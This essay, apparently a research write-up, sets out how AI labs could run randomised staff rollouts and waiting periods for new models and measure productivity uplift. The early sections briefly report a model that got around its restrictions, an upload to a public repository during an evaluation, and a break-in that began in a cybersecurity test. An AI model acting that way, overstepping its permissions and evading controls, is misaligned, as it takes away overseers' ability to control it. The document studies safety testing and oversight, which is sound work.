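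The lab would first send an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If the lab later swapped in a different version, the fingerprint would not match. For the next X days, the lab could use that checkpoint only for safety testing, though it could keep training the model. annawang considered blocking further training too, but thought labs would respond by saving fewer checkpoints for testing.

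The rule would apply to a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A lab that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one named checkpoint, such as a corrected model needed to counter one already causing damage. annawang expects the wait to lengthen over time because more capable models can have problems that are hard to find in a few days, such as those that appear only in long tasks or among large groups of agents.

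Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a narrower rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a halt to AI development but calls for laws that include speed limits on AI improving itself. He suggests that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

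This wait is meant to slow progress as well as to allow testing. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, doubt that it would slow progress much. Using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, they estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. They expect a short delay because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The estimate depends heavily on one forecasting model, but this reasoning is plausible. It suggests that a trial in which a comparison group keeps the previous model for a month would probably not hold the lab back much either.

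A lab can also delay public release while its own staff keep using the model. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against such delays unless the lab also delays development and internal use. Brinton would go further and let labs use only publicly released models for their own research, so that outsiders could see what the labs were working with. That rule would prevent a randomised trial of an unreleased model on AI research, but a lab could still run a trial after release if the comparison group agreed to keep using the old model.

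### Delay compared with gradual access

Delaying access limits exposure, while expanding it gradually produces evidence from real use. Suppose the new model at the 800-person lab has a fault that tests miss and that affects 1 in 200 users each week. If the lab waits 14 days and then gives everyone access, the fault affects nobody during the wait and about four people in the following week. If the lab instead gives 50 people access during those 14 days, it has roughly a 39% chance of seeing the fault at least once before anyone else is exposed.

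The delay looks better if one serious failure would be intolerable, or if testing can find the fault. With longer testing, OpenAI might have found some of its model's failures before staff ran into them, and the upload to the public repository did happen during an evaluation. But a rule that exempts safety testing would not prevent failures during the tests, so the tests themselves need isolation and monitoring. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a cybersecurity evaluation, which would presumably have counted as safety testing, so a waiting period would not have prevented it.

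A fixed period is easy for an auditor to check, but a lab could hold a checkpoint for 14 days and learn very little about it. A gradual rollout is harder to check, because a lab can call almost any rollout gradual and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it expanded access because the results were good or because staff were impatient.

The most sensible course is to test the model in isolation first, then give it to a small group of users. During the isolated testing, the lab can randomly assign staff to groups and record how everyone works with the old model. A rule like annawang's would also make the trial cleaner, because the lab could not switch to a newly saved checkpoint halfway through.

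### What a comparison group would have added

No AI lab has publicly reported randomising its staff's access to a new model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, but no randomised comparison of employees. A lab may have run one privately, but the closest public examples come from other settings, such as the technology firm that randomised AI tools among its sales and support staff.

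OpenAI's account of its long-running model shows that the model could get around its restrictions, an important finding that does not require a comparison group. The account also offers a rough comparison on the NanoGPT task, where earlier models attempted the same thing and gave up. But it does not show how much more often the new model misbehaved in employees' ordinary work, which would require a comparison group.

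A count of incidents would not have shown whether the new model misbehaved more often than the old one, because staff may have used the two models for different amounts of time. If the monitors had flagged 12 sessions with the new model and 3 with the old one, but staff had used the new model for eight times as many hours, the new model would have had half as many flagged sessions per hour.

It is just as hard to tell why things went well after OpenAI restored access. The company had changed the training, the monitoring and the controls available to users before staff got the model back. Employees who knew about the earlier failures may also have become more careful about what they asked it to do. The replay avoids some of these problems because it starts from the same situations, but it covered only a few, and OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong in each. OpenAI also noted that a rerun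 does not always reproduce the misbehaviour. Running every situation many times, with and without the new safeguards, would give a better idea of how much they helped.

OpenAI also did not publish measurements of how much the model sped up its staff's work or how much time they lost when the monitor interrupted them. Both would have helped in deciding how cautious the monitor should be.

OpenAI had a good opportunity to find out when it restored limited access. If 100 employees had wanted the model and OpenAI had been ready to admit 50, it could have chosen those 50 at random and kept the other 50 on the previous model, monitoring both groups equally closely. This would have added no risk, since it would have admitted 50 people anyway. After a month, it could have compared how much work the groups completed and how often their models did something unwanted. With only 50 people in each group,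 it would probably have detected only large differences. The comparison would not have shown which of the new safeguards mattered. To learn that, OpenAI would have had to give some employees the model without them, which would have been hard to justify after what had happened the first time.

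## Assigning access to the new model at random

A lab that assigns access at random must first choose whether to randomise people, tasks or whole teams. It can also randomise which weeks a team has the new model, or when each team first gets it. Companies outside the AI labs have already rolled out AI tools both with and without randomisation.

### Two rollouts outside AI labs

In the autumn of 2020, a large software company began giving its customer-support agents an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested replies during chats. Only two trainers ran the introductory sessions and the budget was limited, so agents got access at different times, and their managers decided who went first. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied the records of 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom received the assistant.

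Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7, a gap of 0.8. But the agents who got it were already stronger, resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand. Controlling for month and location reduced the estimated effect to 0.47. Comparing each agent with their own earlier record and controlling for experience reduced it to 0.30, or about 15%.

That last figure is right only if the chosen agents would otherwise have improved at the same rate as everyone else. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues based the estimate on when an agent's team first got access, and it rose to 0.55 chats an hour. The assistant probably helped, but it is hard to say whether it added 0.30 chats an hour or nearly twice that.

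The company had run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers had no information on who was in the control group, so they had to compare the treated workers with all the remaining workers. A lab should keep a full record of its random assignment, including the names of staff who did not get the model.

The company could have drawn lots for its training places at little extra cost. The technology firm mentioned earlier did randomise access for its sales and support staff, in 2024 and 2025. According to the registry entry for *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, by Nicholas Bloom and Gideon Moore of Stanford, the tools included an assistant that listens to calls and makes suggestions. Thousands of employees took part for several quarters before everyone got the tools. A customer might speak to several employees, so the firm put those employees in the same group.

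Because of the draw, Bloom and Moore do not have to assume that the two groups would have improved at the same rate, but their entry reports no results. They registered the study in May 2026, after the experiment had run, so the registration cannot show that they chose their outcomes before anyone had seen the data. Two of those outcomes repeat an analysis the firm had already done.

### Comparing the new model with the previous one

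Both companies compared workers who had an AI tool with workers who did not. An AI lab's engineers already use AI all day. If the lab took it away from 400 of them for a month, it would lose a great deal of work and learn nothing that would help it decide whether to replace its current model. The practical comparison is therefore between the new model and the previous one.

The drawback is that the difference between two successive models may be much smaller than the difference between having a model and having none. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models or none. Having any model raised their basic earnings per minute by 81%. But among those given a model, having one released a year later cut the time for a task by only about 8%.

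Merali also found that models trained with ten times as much computing power cut task time by 6.3%. An earlier experiment with translators, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), found a 12.3% reduction. Merali's participants used a simple chat window with few tools, so the differences between today's models, which can work alone for hours, may be larger. Even so, a lab that finishes a new model every few months should plan its trial to detect a modest effect.

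Both models also need to stay the same throughout the trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing more requests while a study was being prepared, though its name had not changed. A lab can avoid this because it controls its own versions. If it has to repair the new model during the trial, it should give the repaired version to the whole new-model group on the same day. The comparison stays fair, although the result then covers two versions.

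### Drawing people, tasks or teams

The simplest method is to draw 400 names at random from the list of 800. This estimates the average effect of giving one person the new model while some colleagues have it and others do not. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, did this with 5,940 recently hired customer-service agents, giving 2,895 of them an AI assistant for four weeks. The method suited Alibaba because its agents worked independently, but engineers at a lab review and reuse one another's code, which can blur the difference between the groups.

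The control group may also press for access. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed a trial in which Microsoft gave some of its developers GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Microsoft ended the trial early, after about eight months, because developers in the control group had heard of such tools and wanted one. The consulting firm Accenture abandoned one of its Copilot experiments after laying off 42% of the participants. A one-month trial leaves less time for layoffs or pressure from the control group to arise.

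A lab can also randomise tasks instead of people. Engineers list their upcoming work and a computer randomly assigns a model to each item, much as METR's trials randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Each engineer uses both models, so differences in skill between engineers largely cancel out and the trial needs fewer participants. Each engineer also gives both models similar work and permissions, which makes the models' misbehaviour easier to compare.

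Randomising by task estimates the new model's effect on tasks that people have already thought of. It misses work that an engineer would attempt only if she knew she had the better model, such as a week-long rewrite. It also works badly when one task affects the next. If the new model writes a set of tests on Monday, the old model may do better on Tuesday because of them. Engineers also have to describe each task before a model is assigned, or they may make the task larger or smaller to suit the model they get.

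The third possibility is to draw 50 of the lab's 100 teams at random and give the new model to everyone in them. At Microsoft, 616 developers entered the draw individually and 1,130 in teams averaging 6.2 people. Drawing teams lets the lab estimate the effect of equipping a whole team, including any gains from working together. That is closer to what will happen when the entire lab has the model and people who share code every day all use the same one.

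Assigning access by team requires more people than assigning it to individuals, because teammates tend to have similar results. They share a manager, a codebase and often a deadline, and one delayed project can lower the whole team's output. Eight people on one team therefore provide less information than eight people from different teams. Assigning by team still seems the best choice for most labs, because their engineers work so closely together.

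### Switching a team back and forth

In a switchback experiment, a team switches between the old and new models, and the lab randomly chooses which one it has in each block of time. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) traces the idea to agricultural experiments of the 1930s and 1940s. The design lets the lab estimate how a team's work differs between periods with the new model and those with the old one. Lasting differences between teams do not affect the result, so the design can be useful to a lab with only a few teams.

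The main problem is carryover, in which the effects of one model continue after the team has switched to the other. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that carryover can badly bias a simple comparison of the "on" and "off" periods, and that discarding the data from just after each switch helps considerably. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends making a new random draw at intervals about as long as the carryover lasts. A ride-hailing company whose changes affect the market for two hours would make a new draw every two hours.

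Carryover lasts much longer in a lab. If it fades after a week, a team could switch every two weeks and discard the first week of each block, leaving four usable weeks out of eight. Some of it may never fade, because the code the new model wrote stays in use and people remember what they learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when technical faults interrupted the support assistant, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they first got it.

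Staff may also plan around the schedule. A team that will lose the new model on Monday might rush its hardest jobs through on Friday, which would inflate the new model's measured use and reduce the old one's. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) offers statistical tests for both carryover and this kind of anticipation, but notes that switchbacks often have few blocks to analyse. A lab could use switchbacks to measure outcomes that respond at once, such as how often a model asks for permission, but they are a poor way to measure a month's output.

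### Randomising the order of the rollout

In a stepped-wedge design, every team starts on the old model, and the teams switch to the new one at fixed times in a random order. *What is a randomization test?* (2022) describes a hospital trial in Melbourne that used this design to study the removal of weekend services such as physiotherapy. Six wards kept the services for the first month, and then one ward lost them in each of the next six months.

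The lab could do the same over five weeks. All 100 teams would use the old model in week 1, and 25 more would get the new one at the start of each later week. This suits a lab that already plans to expand access gradually, and no team has to wait more than four weeks. The lab can estimate the new model's effect by comparing teams that have it with teams still waiting in the same week, and by comparing each team's work before and after it switches.

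The share of teams with the new model rises every week, so the analysis has to separate the model's effect from anything else that changes during the rollout. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Randomised Cluster Trial using a generalized pairwise comparison approach* (2026) describes such time trends as an intrinsic problem of the stepped-wedge design. In Melbourne, patients tended to stay longer after the wards lost their weekend services, but that alone did not show that the cuts were the cause.

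Another problem is that no team is left on the old model in the final week. *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (2026) points out that the longest exposure to the new treatment also occurs only in this period. In the lab's rollout, the first 25 teams would reach their fourth week with the new model just as the last comparison team switched to it. If people need a month to learn to use the model well, the trial would miss much of the model's benefit. The lab can avoid this by keeping some teams, perhaps 20, on the old model until the end of week 5.

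A rollout can also happen too quickly for its effect to be measured precisely. The third company in the study by Cui and colleagues, an electronics manufacturer, invited 3,054 developers in random order to use Copilot, but some teams got access only six weeks before others. The estimated effect was a 54% increase in completed code changes, with a standard error of 43 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore ran from a fall of about 30% to a rise of nearly 140%.

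Statisticians disagree about the stepped wedge design. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (2021) cites papers that advise against it, and one that defends it when the alternative is no randomised trial at all. If a lab can safely give the new model to half its teams at once, it will usually learn more by doing so and making the other half wait a month. The stepped wedge is a reasonable choice when safety requires a more gradual rollout.

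### Balancing roles and seniority

In Microsoft's trial, 61% of the developers offered Copilot were in junior positions, compared with 55% of the control group. Chance can easily produce such a difference. It mattered here because less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and seemed to gain more from it.

A lab can prevent this by stratifying, or sorting teams into similar sets and making a separate draw in each. If 40 of its teams do research, 36 maintain infrastructure and 24 build products, it would draw half of each set, or 20, 18 and 12 teams. It could also split each set into teams with more and fewer senior staff. The three-week workplace trial of Copilot in *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) used a related method, blocked randomisation. Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested stratifying by experience with AI as well. The lab should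 not create too many sets, because a set with only one team cannot be balanced.

Stratifying also helps the lab see who benefits. At Alibaba, customers' ratings rose by an average of only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, but they rose by 0.81 points for the agents who previously had the lowest ratings and fell by 0.28 for those who had the highest. An AI lab might care more about its best researchers than about its average employee. However, results for a single role come from far fewer people, so they are likely to be uncertain.

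### Access and actual use

People given access to a tool do not always use it. In the first two weeks of Microsoft's trial, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up. Two reminder emails the following February raised the share to 42.5% within two weeks.

Dropping the people who never used the new model would bring back the bias that random assignment removed, because users and non-users differ. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this bias. It is the average result of everyone assigned to the new model minus the average result of everyone assigned to the old one, whatever they actually used.

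The lab can then estimate the effect among people who use the new model because they were assigned to it. It divides the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in usage:

$$\text{effect among users} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{new}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{comparison}}}{U_{\text{new}} - U_{\text{comparison}}}$$

Here *Ȳ* is a group's average result and *U* is the share of the group that uses the new model. Suppose the model adds one completed code change a month for anyone who uses it. If 70% of the new-model group use it, and 5% of the comparison group also find a way to use it, the groups' averages will differ by only 0.65 changes a month. Dividing this by the difference in use, which is also 0.65, gives the true effect of one change a month.

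The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who is assigned to the new model.
- Assignment makes a real difference to usage. If the usage rates are nearly equal, the lab is dividing by almost zero and the answer is meaningless.
- Assignment affects people's results only through their own use of the model.
- Assignment does not make anyone less likely to use it.

The third assumption is doubtful in a lab. An engineer who never opens the new model may still spend her week reviewing code that her teammates wrote with it. If this changes her output, the formula wrongly attributes the change to the people who used the model. Ni and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind among the 18% of agents who had the assistant but never used it. That result is less reassuring for a software team than for people who work separately.

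At Alibaba, agents used the assistant's suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats, and the estimated effects of using it were about four times as large as those of having access to it. Access reduced the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, while using the assistant in every chat would have reduced it by 27.6%.

The intention-to-treat effect is the better main result, because it needs fewer assumptions and measures what happens when the lab opens access. But it can understate the eventual benefit. Cui and colleagues warn managers against using early adoption rates to predict later ones, since use of Copilot grew considerably during the trials.

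### Hiding which model is which

In a drug trial, a placebo can keep patients from knowing which treatment they have. This is called blinding, and it is rarely possible when a trial compares AI with no AI. But a lab comparing two models can offer both through the same coding tool under the same neutral name. Blinding would help because people who know they have the newest model may try harder, overlook its mistakes or report saving more time than they did.

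The staff of an AI lab are unusually likely to guess which model they have been given. Some of them built the new model, and others will notice that it is slower, writes differently or solves a problem the old one could never solve. Two colleagues can also ask their models the same question and compare answers. To check the blinding, the lab can ask people after a few days which model they think they have. If they have no idea, about half should be right, so 300 correct answers out of 400 would show that the blinding had failed. Asking early is best, because someone whose month went well may conclude from that alone that she had the new model.

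Successful blinding also causes problems. People who don't know they have a more capable model may keep giving it the small jobs that suited the old one. If its main advantage is being able to work alone for a day, the trial would miss most of the uplift. Staff may also supervise the model less carefully if they don't know that it is new and that it might exceed its permissions.

A lab would probably do better to tell staff which model they have and hide this from the people who judge the results. It could remove the model's name from a sample of code before experts grade it, and from flagged sessions before investigators read them. Paskov and colleagues report that experts see this as a partial remedy. It removes bias from the judging, but staff's expectations can still affect how they work.

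### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the 800 staff work in 100 teams of eight, and the lab gives half of them access to the new model. Whether this is enough people depends on how large an effect the lab wants to detect. Statisticians usually measure the size of an effect in standard deviations, and the standard deviation describes how widely people's results vary around the average.

A common target effect size is 0.2 standard deviations. Before the trial at Microsoft, developers completed an average of 0.86 code changes a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49, so an effect of this size would be an increase of 0.3 changes a week, or 35%. Monthly averages vary less than weekly ones, so 0.2 standard deviations of a monthly average would be a smaller percentage.

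If the lab assigns people individually, the number it needs in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the effect in standard deviations. The first *z* is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For an effect of 0.2, the lab needs

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 392$$

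people per group, so its 400 are just enough.

If it assigns whole teams, it has to multiply this number by the design effect,

$$DE = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the size of a team and ρ is the correlation between teammates' results. If ρ is 0, teammates are no more alike than strangers, and if it is 1, their results are identical. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. The lab now needs about 667 people per group, or 1,334 in total, and it has only 800.

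The lab can turn the calculation around to find the smallest effect that its 400 people per group can detect with 80% power:

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.7}{400}} \approx 0.26$$

The trial is more likely to miss a true effect smaller than this, so a statistically insignificant result would not show that the new model was useless. The margin of error is about 0.18 standard deviations in either direction, so an estimate of 0.05 would be compatible with anything from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.23.

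The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and the required sample size depends heavily on it. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for training programmes. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients’ satisfaction with care*, a workplace trial, assumed 0.037, based on a study of Italian public servants. At 0.037, the lab would need about 494 people per group. The lab can estimate its own correlation from staff's work before the rollout, for example during an A/A test.

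The number of teams usually matters more than their size. If the lab assigned ten departments of 80 people instead of 100 teams of eight, the same correlation would give a design effect of 8.9, and its 800 staff would provide about as much information as 90 people assigned individually. People in a large department are probably less alike than teammates, but even a correlation of 0.02 would give a design effect of 2.6.

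The lab can recover much of the lost power by measuring everyone's work before the rollout. Somebody who completed many code changes last month will probably do so again, and the analysis can subtract this predictable part. If *r* is the correlation between people's earlier and later results, the number of people needed is multiplied by

$$1 - r^2$$

*Problem-solving in caregiver-counselling (PLiP Study)*, the plan for a trial of support for family caregivers, adjusted for earlier measurements of the outcome. Assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the earlier and later measurements, the trial needed 52 people per group to detect a standardised effect of 0.4, before allowing for clustering. Without the earlier measurements, it would have needed about 98 per group.

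The table shows the same calculation for the lab, assuming that earlier results predict differences between teams as accurately as they predict differences within teams.

| Assignment | Correlation with earlier results | People per group needed to detect 0.2 | Smallest detectable effect with 400 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By person | Not used | 392 | 0.20 |
| By person | 0.7 | 200 | 0.14 |
| By team | Not used | 667 | 0.26 |
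| By team | 0.5 | 500 | 0.22 |
| By team | 0.7 | 340 | 0.18 |

These figures are for the intention-to-treat effect. If usage differs by only 65 percentage points between the groups, an overall effect of 0.26 requires an effect of 0.40 among the people who use the model. Reminding staff to try it can therefore help as much as enlarging the trial.

To detect an effect of 0.2 when assigning access by team, the lab needs earlier results that have a correlation of at least 0.63 with results during the trial. One week's count of code changes probably varies too much for that, so the lab should average several months of records if it has them. It also has to record the earlier work the same way for both groups and finish before anyone learns the result of the draw.

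## Measuring how much the new model helps staff

Once the lab has assigned staff to groups, it could compare how long they take to do a task, how much they produce, how good the work is, or how much the work is worth to the lab. A new model can change each of these by a different amount. METR has been trying to measure AI's effect on programmers and researchers since early 2025, and it has run into problems with all four measures.

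### What to count

Time is easy to record when people do one job at a time, but many no longer do. Developers told METR in late 2025 that they often worked on something unrelated while an agent, an AI system that carries out a task by itself, did a job for them. This made it hard for them to say how long the job had taken.

Suppose an engineer with the old model does her tasks one after another, at three hours each. With the new model she starts three tasks at 9:00, switches between them, and finishes all three at 15:00. In six hours she has finished three tasks instead of two, and each took two hours of her attention instead of three. But measured from start to finish, each task took six hours, so the new model looks half as fast as the old one. The lab can avoid this problem by comparing how much people get done in a fixed period, such as a month.

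The trial then needs a measure of output, and the simplest measures can greatly overstate the productivity gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, discussed two likely reasons. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this at Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce an eightfold increase in code to a 4.4-fold one. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. At METR, this included a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depended on one another, and a complete reworking of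 a project's statistics for one quick check.

Comparing two models reduces the problem because both groups use AI, but it does not remove it. If the new model writes 30% more lines for the same function, its users will look more productive than they are. The lab can check for this by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the length of their code.

A new model can raise or lower the quality of staff's work, which measuring time alone would miss. Some of METR's developers said that they wrote more tests or documentation, or produced code of a different standard, depending on whether they had AI. A model may save no time but leave the code properly tested, or it may produce code quickly that colleagues have to repair the next month. Besides having experts grade the work blind, the lab can count how many changes staff later reverse or repair. It should keep counting for some weeks after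 the trial ends, because many faults take that long to appear.

The lab cares most about the value of the work, which is the hardest thing to measure because people with a better model change what they work on. METR (2026) separates the speed-up on "old tasks", which people did before they had the tool, from the speed-up on "new tasks", which they do once they have it.

Suppose the engineer spends 30 hours a week on training code and 10 on charts and dashboards. The new model makes her 1.25 times as fast at training code and 10 times as fast at dashboards. She could now do her old week's work in 25 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.6. But she still spends 30 hours on training code and 10 on dashboards, so she produces far more dashboards. Her new week's work would have taken 137.5 hours with the old model, a speed-up of about 3.4.

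The value of her week has probably risen by something in between. She could have done 1.6 times as much of everything, so if she chose a different mix, she presumably thought it was worth more. On the other hand, most of the extra dashboards were not worth making when they took ten times as long, so it would be wrong to value them at the hours they would once have cost. METR expects this ordering in general:

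$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

The ordering depends on people choosing their tasks sensibly, and they may not. Kwa suspects that coding with AI has become more fun, and that some people now spend too much time on it.

A lab could give senior researchers short descriptions of what pairs of teams achieved in a month, without naming the models they used, and ask which team's work was worth more. This measure would be crude, but teams would not score higher for writing verbose code or building dashboards nobody wanted. The lab should also name one main outcome before the trial starts. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% threshold and the model affects none of them, it still has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false positive.

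Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who had struggled with similar problems. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, describes how AI systems, the baseline for comparison and users' skill all change quickly enough to undermine the usual assumptions of an experiment. A lab that records results weekly can at least see whether the gap between its groups widens as people learn to use the new model.

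### METR's trials

In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work through 246 tasks in their own projects, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much. The error in the participants' estimates still matters, because they were skilled people judging work they had just done and were still wrong by about 40 percentage points.

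That August, METR began the larger trial mentioned earlier, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long either group took.

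METR thinks AI probably helped more than this, because developers held some tasks back from the trial. One admitted to avoiding any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out even a few such tasks can greatly reduce the measured saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would halve the total, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

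METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse, because some developers may no longer have thought it worth working without AI. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Random assignment doesn't prevent this problem, because developers abandon the tasks after they are assigned. If they abandon the longest ones, working without AI looks faster than it is.

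By November 2026, METR had a different design. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model.) METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so METR put the speed-up at 1.8 times.

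The pilot's 1.8-fold speedup is much bigger than the roughly 8% difference that Merali found between models released a year apart, perhaps because agents can now edit a script, run it, time it and try again. The task also suited agents unusually well, because they could tell at once whether a script had become faster, whereas a researcher choosing between two ideas for training a model may wait weeks to learn which was better. The pilot used only one task, and two METR researchers published it as an unpolished note, so a lab should not assume that its own staff would speed up as much.

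The design solves the refusal problem because nobody has to work without AI and nobody chooses which tasks to submit. An engineer who would refuse to spend 20 hours without AI on a job that takes 2 hours with it may well agree to spend 8 hours with an older model on a job that would take 4.4 with the latest one. Nobody in the lab's trial would have to work without AI either, because the comparison group keeps the previous model. Staff could still postpone their most ambitious jobs until they get the new model, but the lab could at least detect this if it records everything they do during the month.

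Fixed tasks allow a more precise comparison than a month of ordinary work because everyone does the same thing, but they miss any benefit from attempting something new. The lab could do both by asking a random sample from each group in its month-long trial to spend one day on fixed tasks. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a set of 50 tasks that take an average of an hour each with AI. It estimates the cost at about $10,000 for every new model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in fields such as AI research. Even the higher figure would be small compared with the cost of developing a model.

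### What staff say about their own productivity

Labs have mostly relied on an easier method, asking people how much AI helps them. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One version asked how many months people would have needed to do equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of them, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

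METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers had been in 2025.

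Anthropic has run several surveys of its own staff. For Claude Opus 4.5, fewer than 20 people, all heavy users, reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, in a comment quoted in *wunan's Shortform*, suggests that these numbers were inflated. METR (2026) reviewed the survey for the next model, Opus 4.6, and thought it provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

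Then came Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic staff reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold. The figure came from a poll of 130 people on Slack. Ryan Greenblatt objected to it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation.) His main complaint was that nobody outside the company could tell what the number meant. Greenblatt listed several possibilities:

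- Everyone at the company might as well be working four hours for every hour that passes, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.
- The company might as well have four times as many employees. This is worth much less, because people have to coordinate and often wait for one another.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is weaker still, because much of it may be work that people took on only because AI made it easy.

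On the first and strongest meaning, Greenblatt guessed that the gain was about 1.55x, though he had little confidence in this figure. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would also put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If he had believed in a true fourfold gain, he would have shortened his median forecast for fully automated coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

A randomised rollout would make staff surveys more useful. At the end of the month, the lab could ask both groups how much more productive AI makes them. Suppose the new-model group says 4 times as productive and the comparison group says 3.2 times. If both groups exaggerate by the same proportion, the errors cancel, and the new model makes people 1.25 times as productive as the old one does. They may not exaggerate equally, since people who know they have the latest model may be more excited about it. But the lab could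 also compare the survey answers with the groups' actual results to learn how accurate its staff's impressions are. It could then interpret later surveys with more confidence, including surveys about models it never tests in a trial.

METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge more soberly than users. The median respondent to its survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considered this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical, and proposed taking AI away from some respondents for a month. In a randomised rollout, the comparison group already goes a month without the new model, so the lab could ask people before the draw how large a bonus they would want in return for waiting.

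### From one person's output to the lab's progress

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not show how much faster the lab is building AI. The gain shrinks at each step from faster coding to better models, because code is only part of a researcher's work, researchers are only part of what a lab needs for research, and research is only one source of better models.

Kwa worked through the first step. If a researcher produces *M* times as much code and used to spend a share β of working time on coding, a standard economic formula gives the increase in that person's total output as

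$$U = M^{\beta}$$

If researchers produce eight times as much code and spend half of their time coding, their output rises by a factor of 2.8, assuming that AI helps only with code. Kwa also tried other assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and writing, and the estimate hardly changed. After allowing for verbose and barely useful code, Kwa settled on about 2.5 for researchers at Anthropic, though some colleagues at METR disagreed.

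Greenblatt suggested a formula for the next step. If labour speeds up by a factor of *L* and the computing power available for experiments grows by a factor of *C*, research speeds up by about

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

A researcher with four times as many ideas cannot test them all on the same number of chips. If *C* stays at 1, a fourfold speed-up of everyone's work makes research only about 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt also assumes that research provides two thirds of AI progress and that the remaining third, which comes from bigger training runs, does not speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast.

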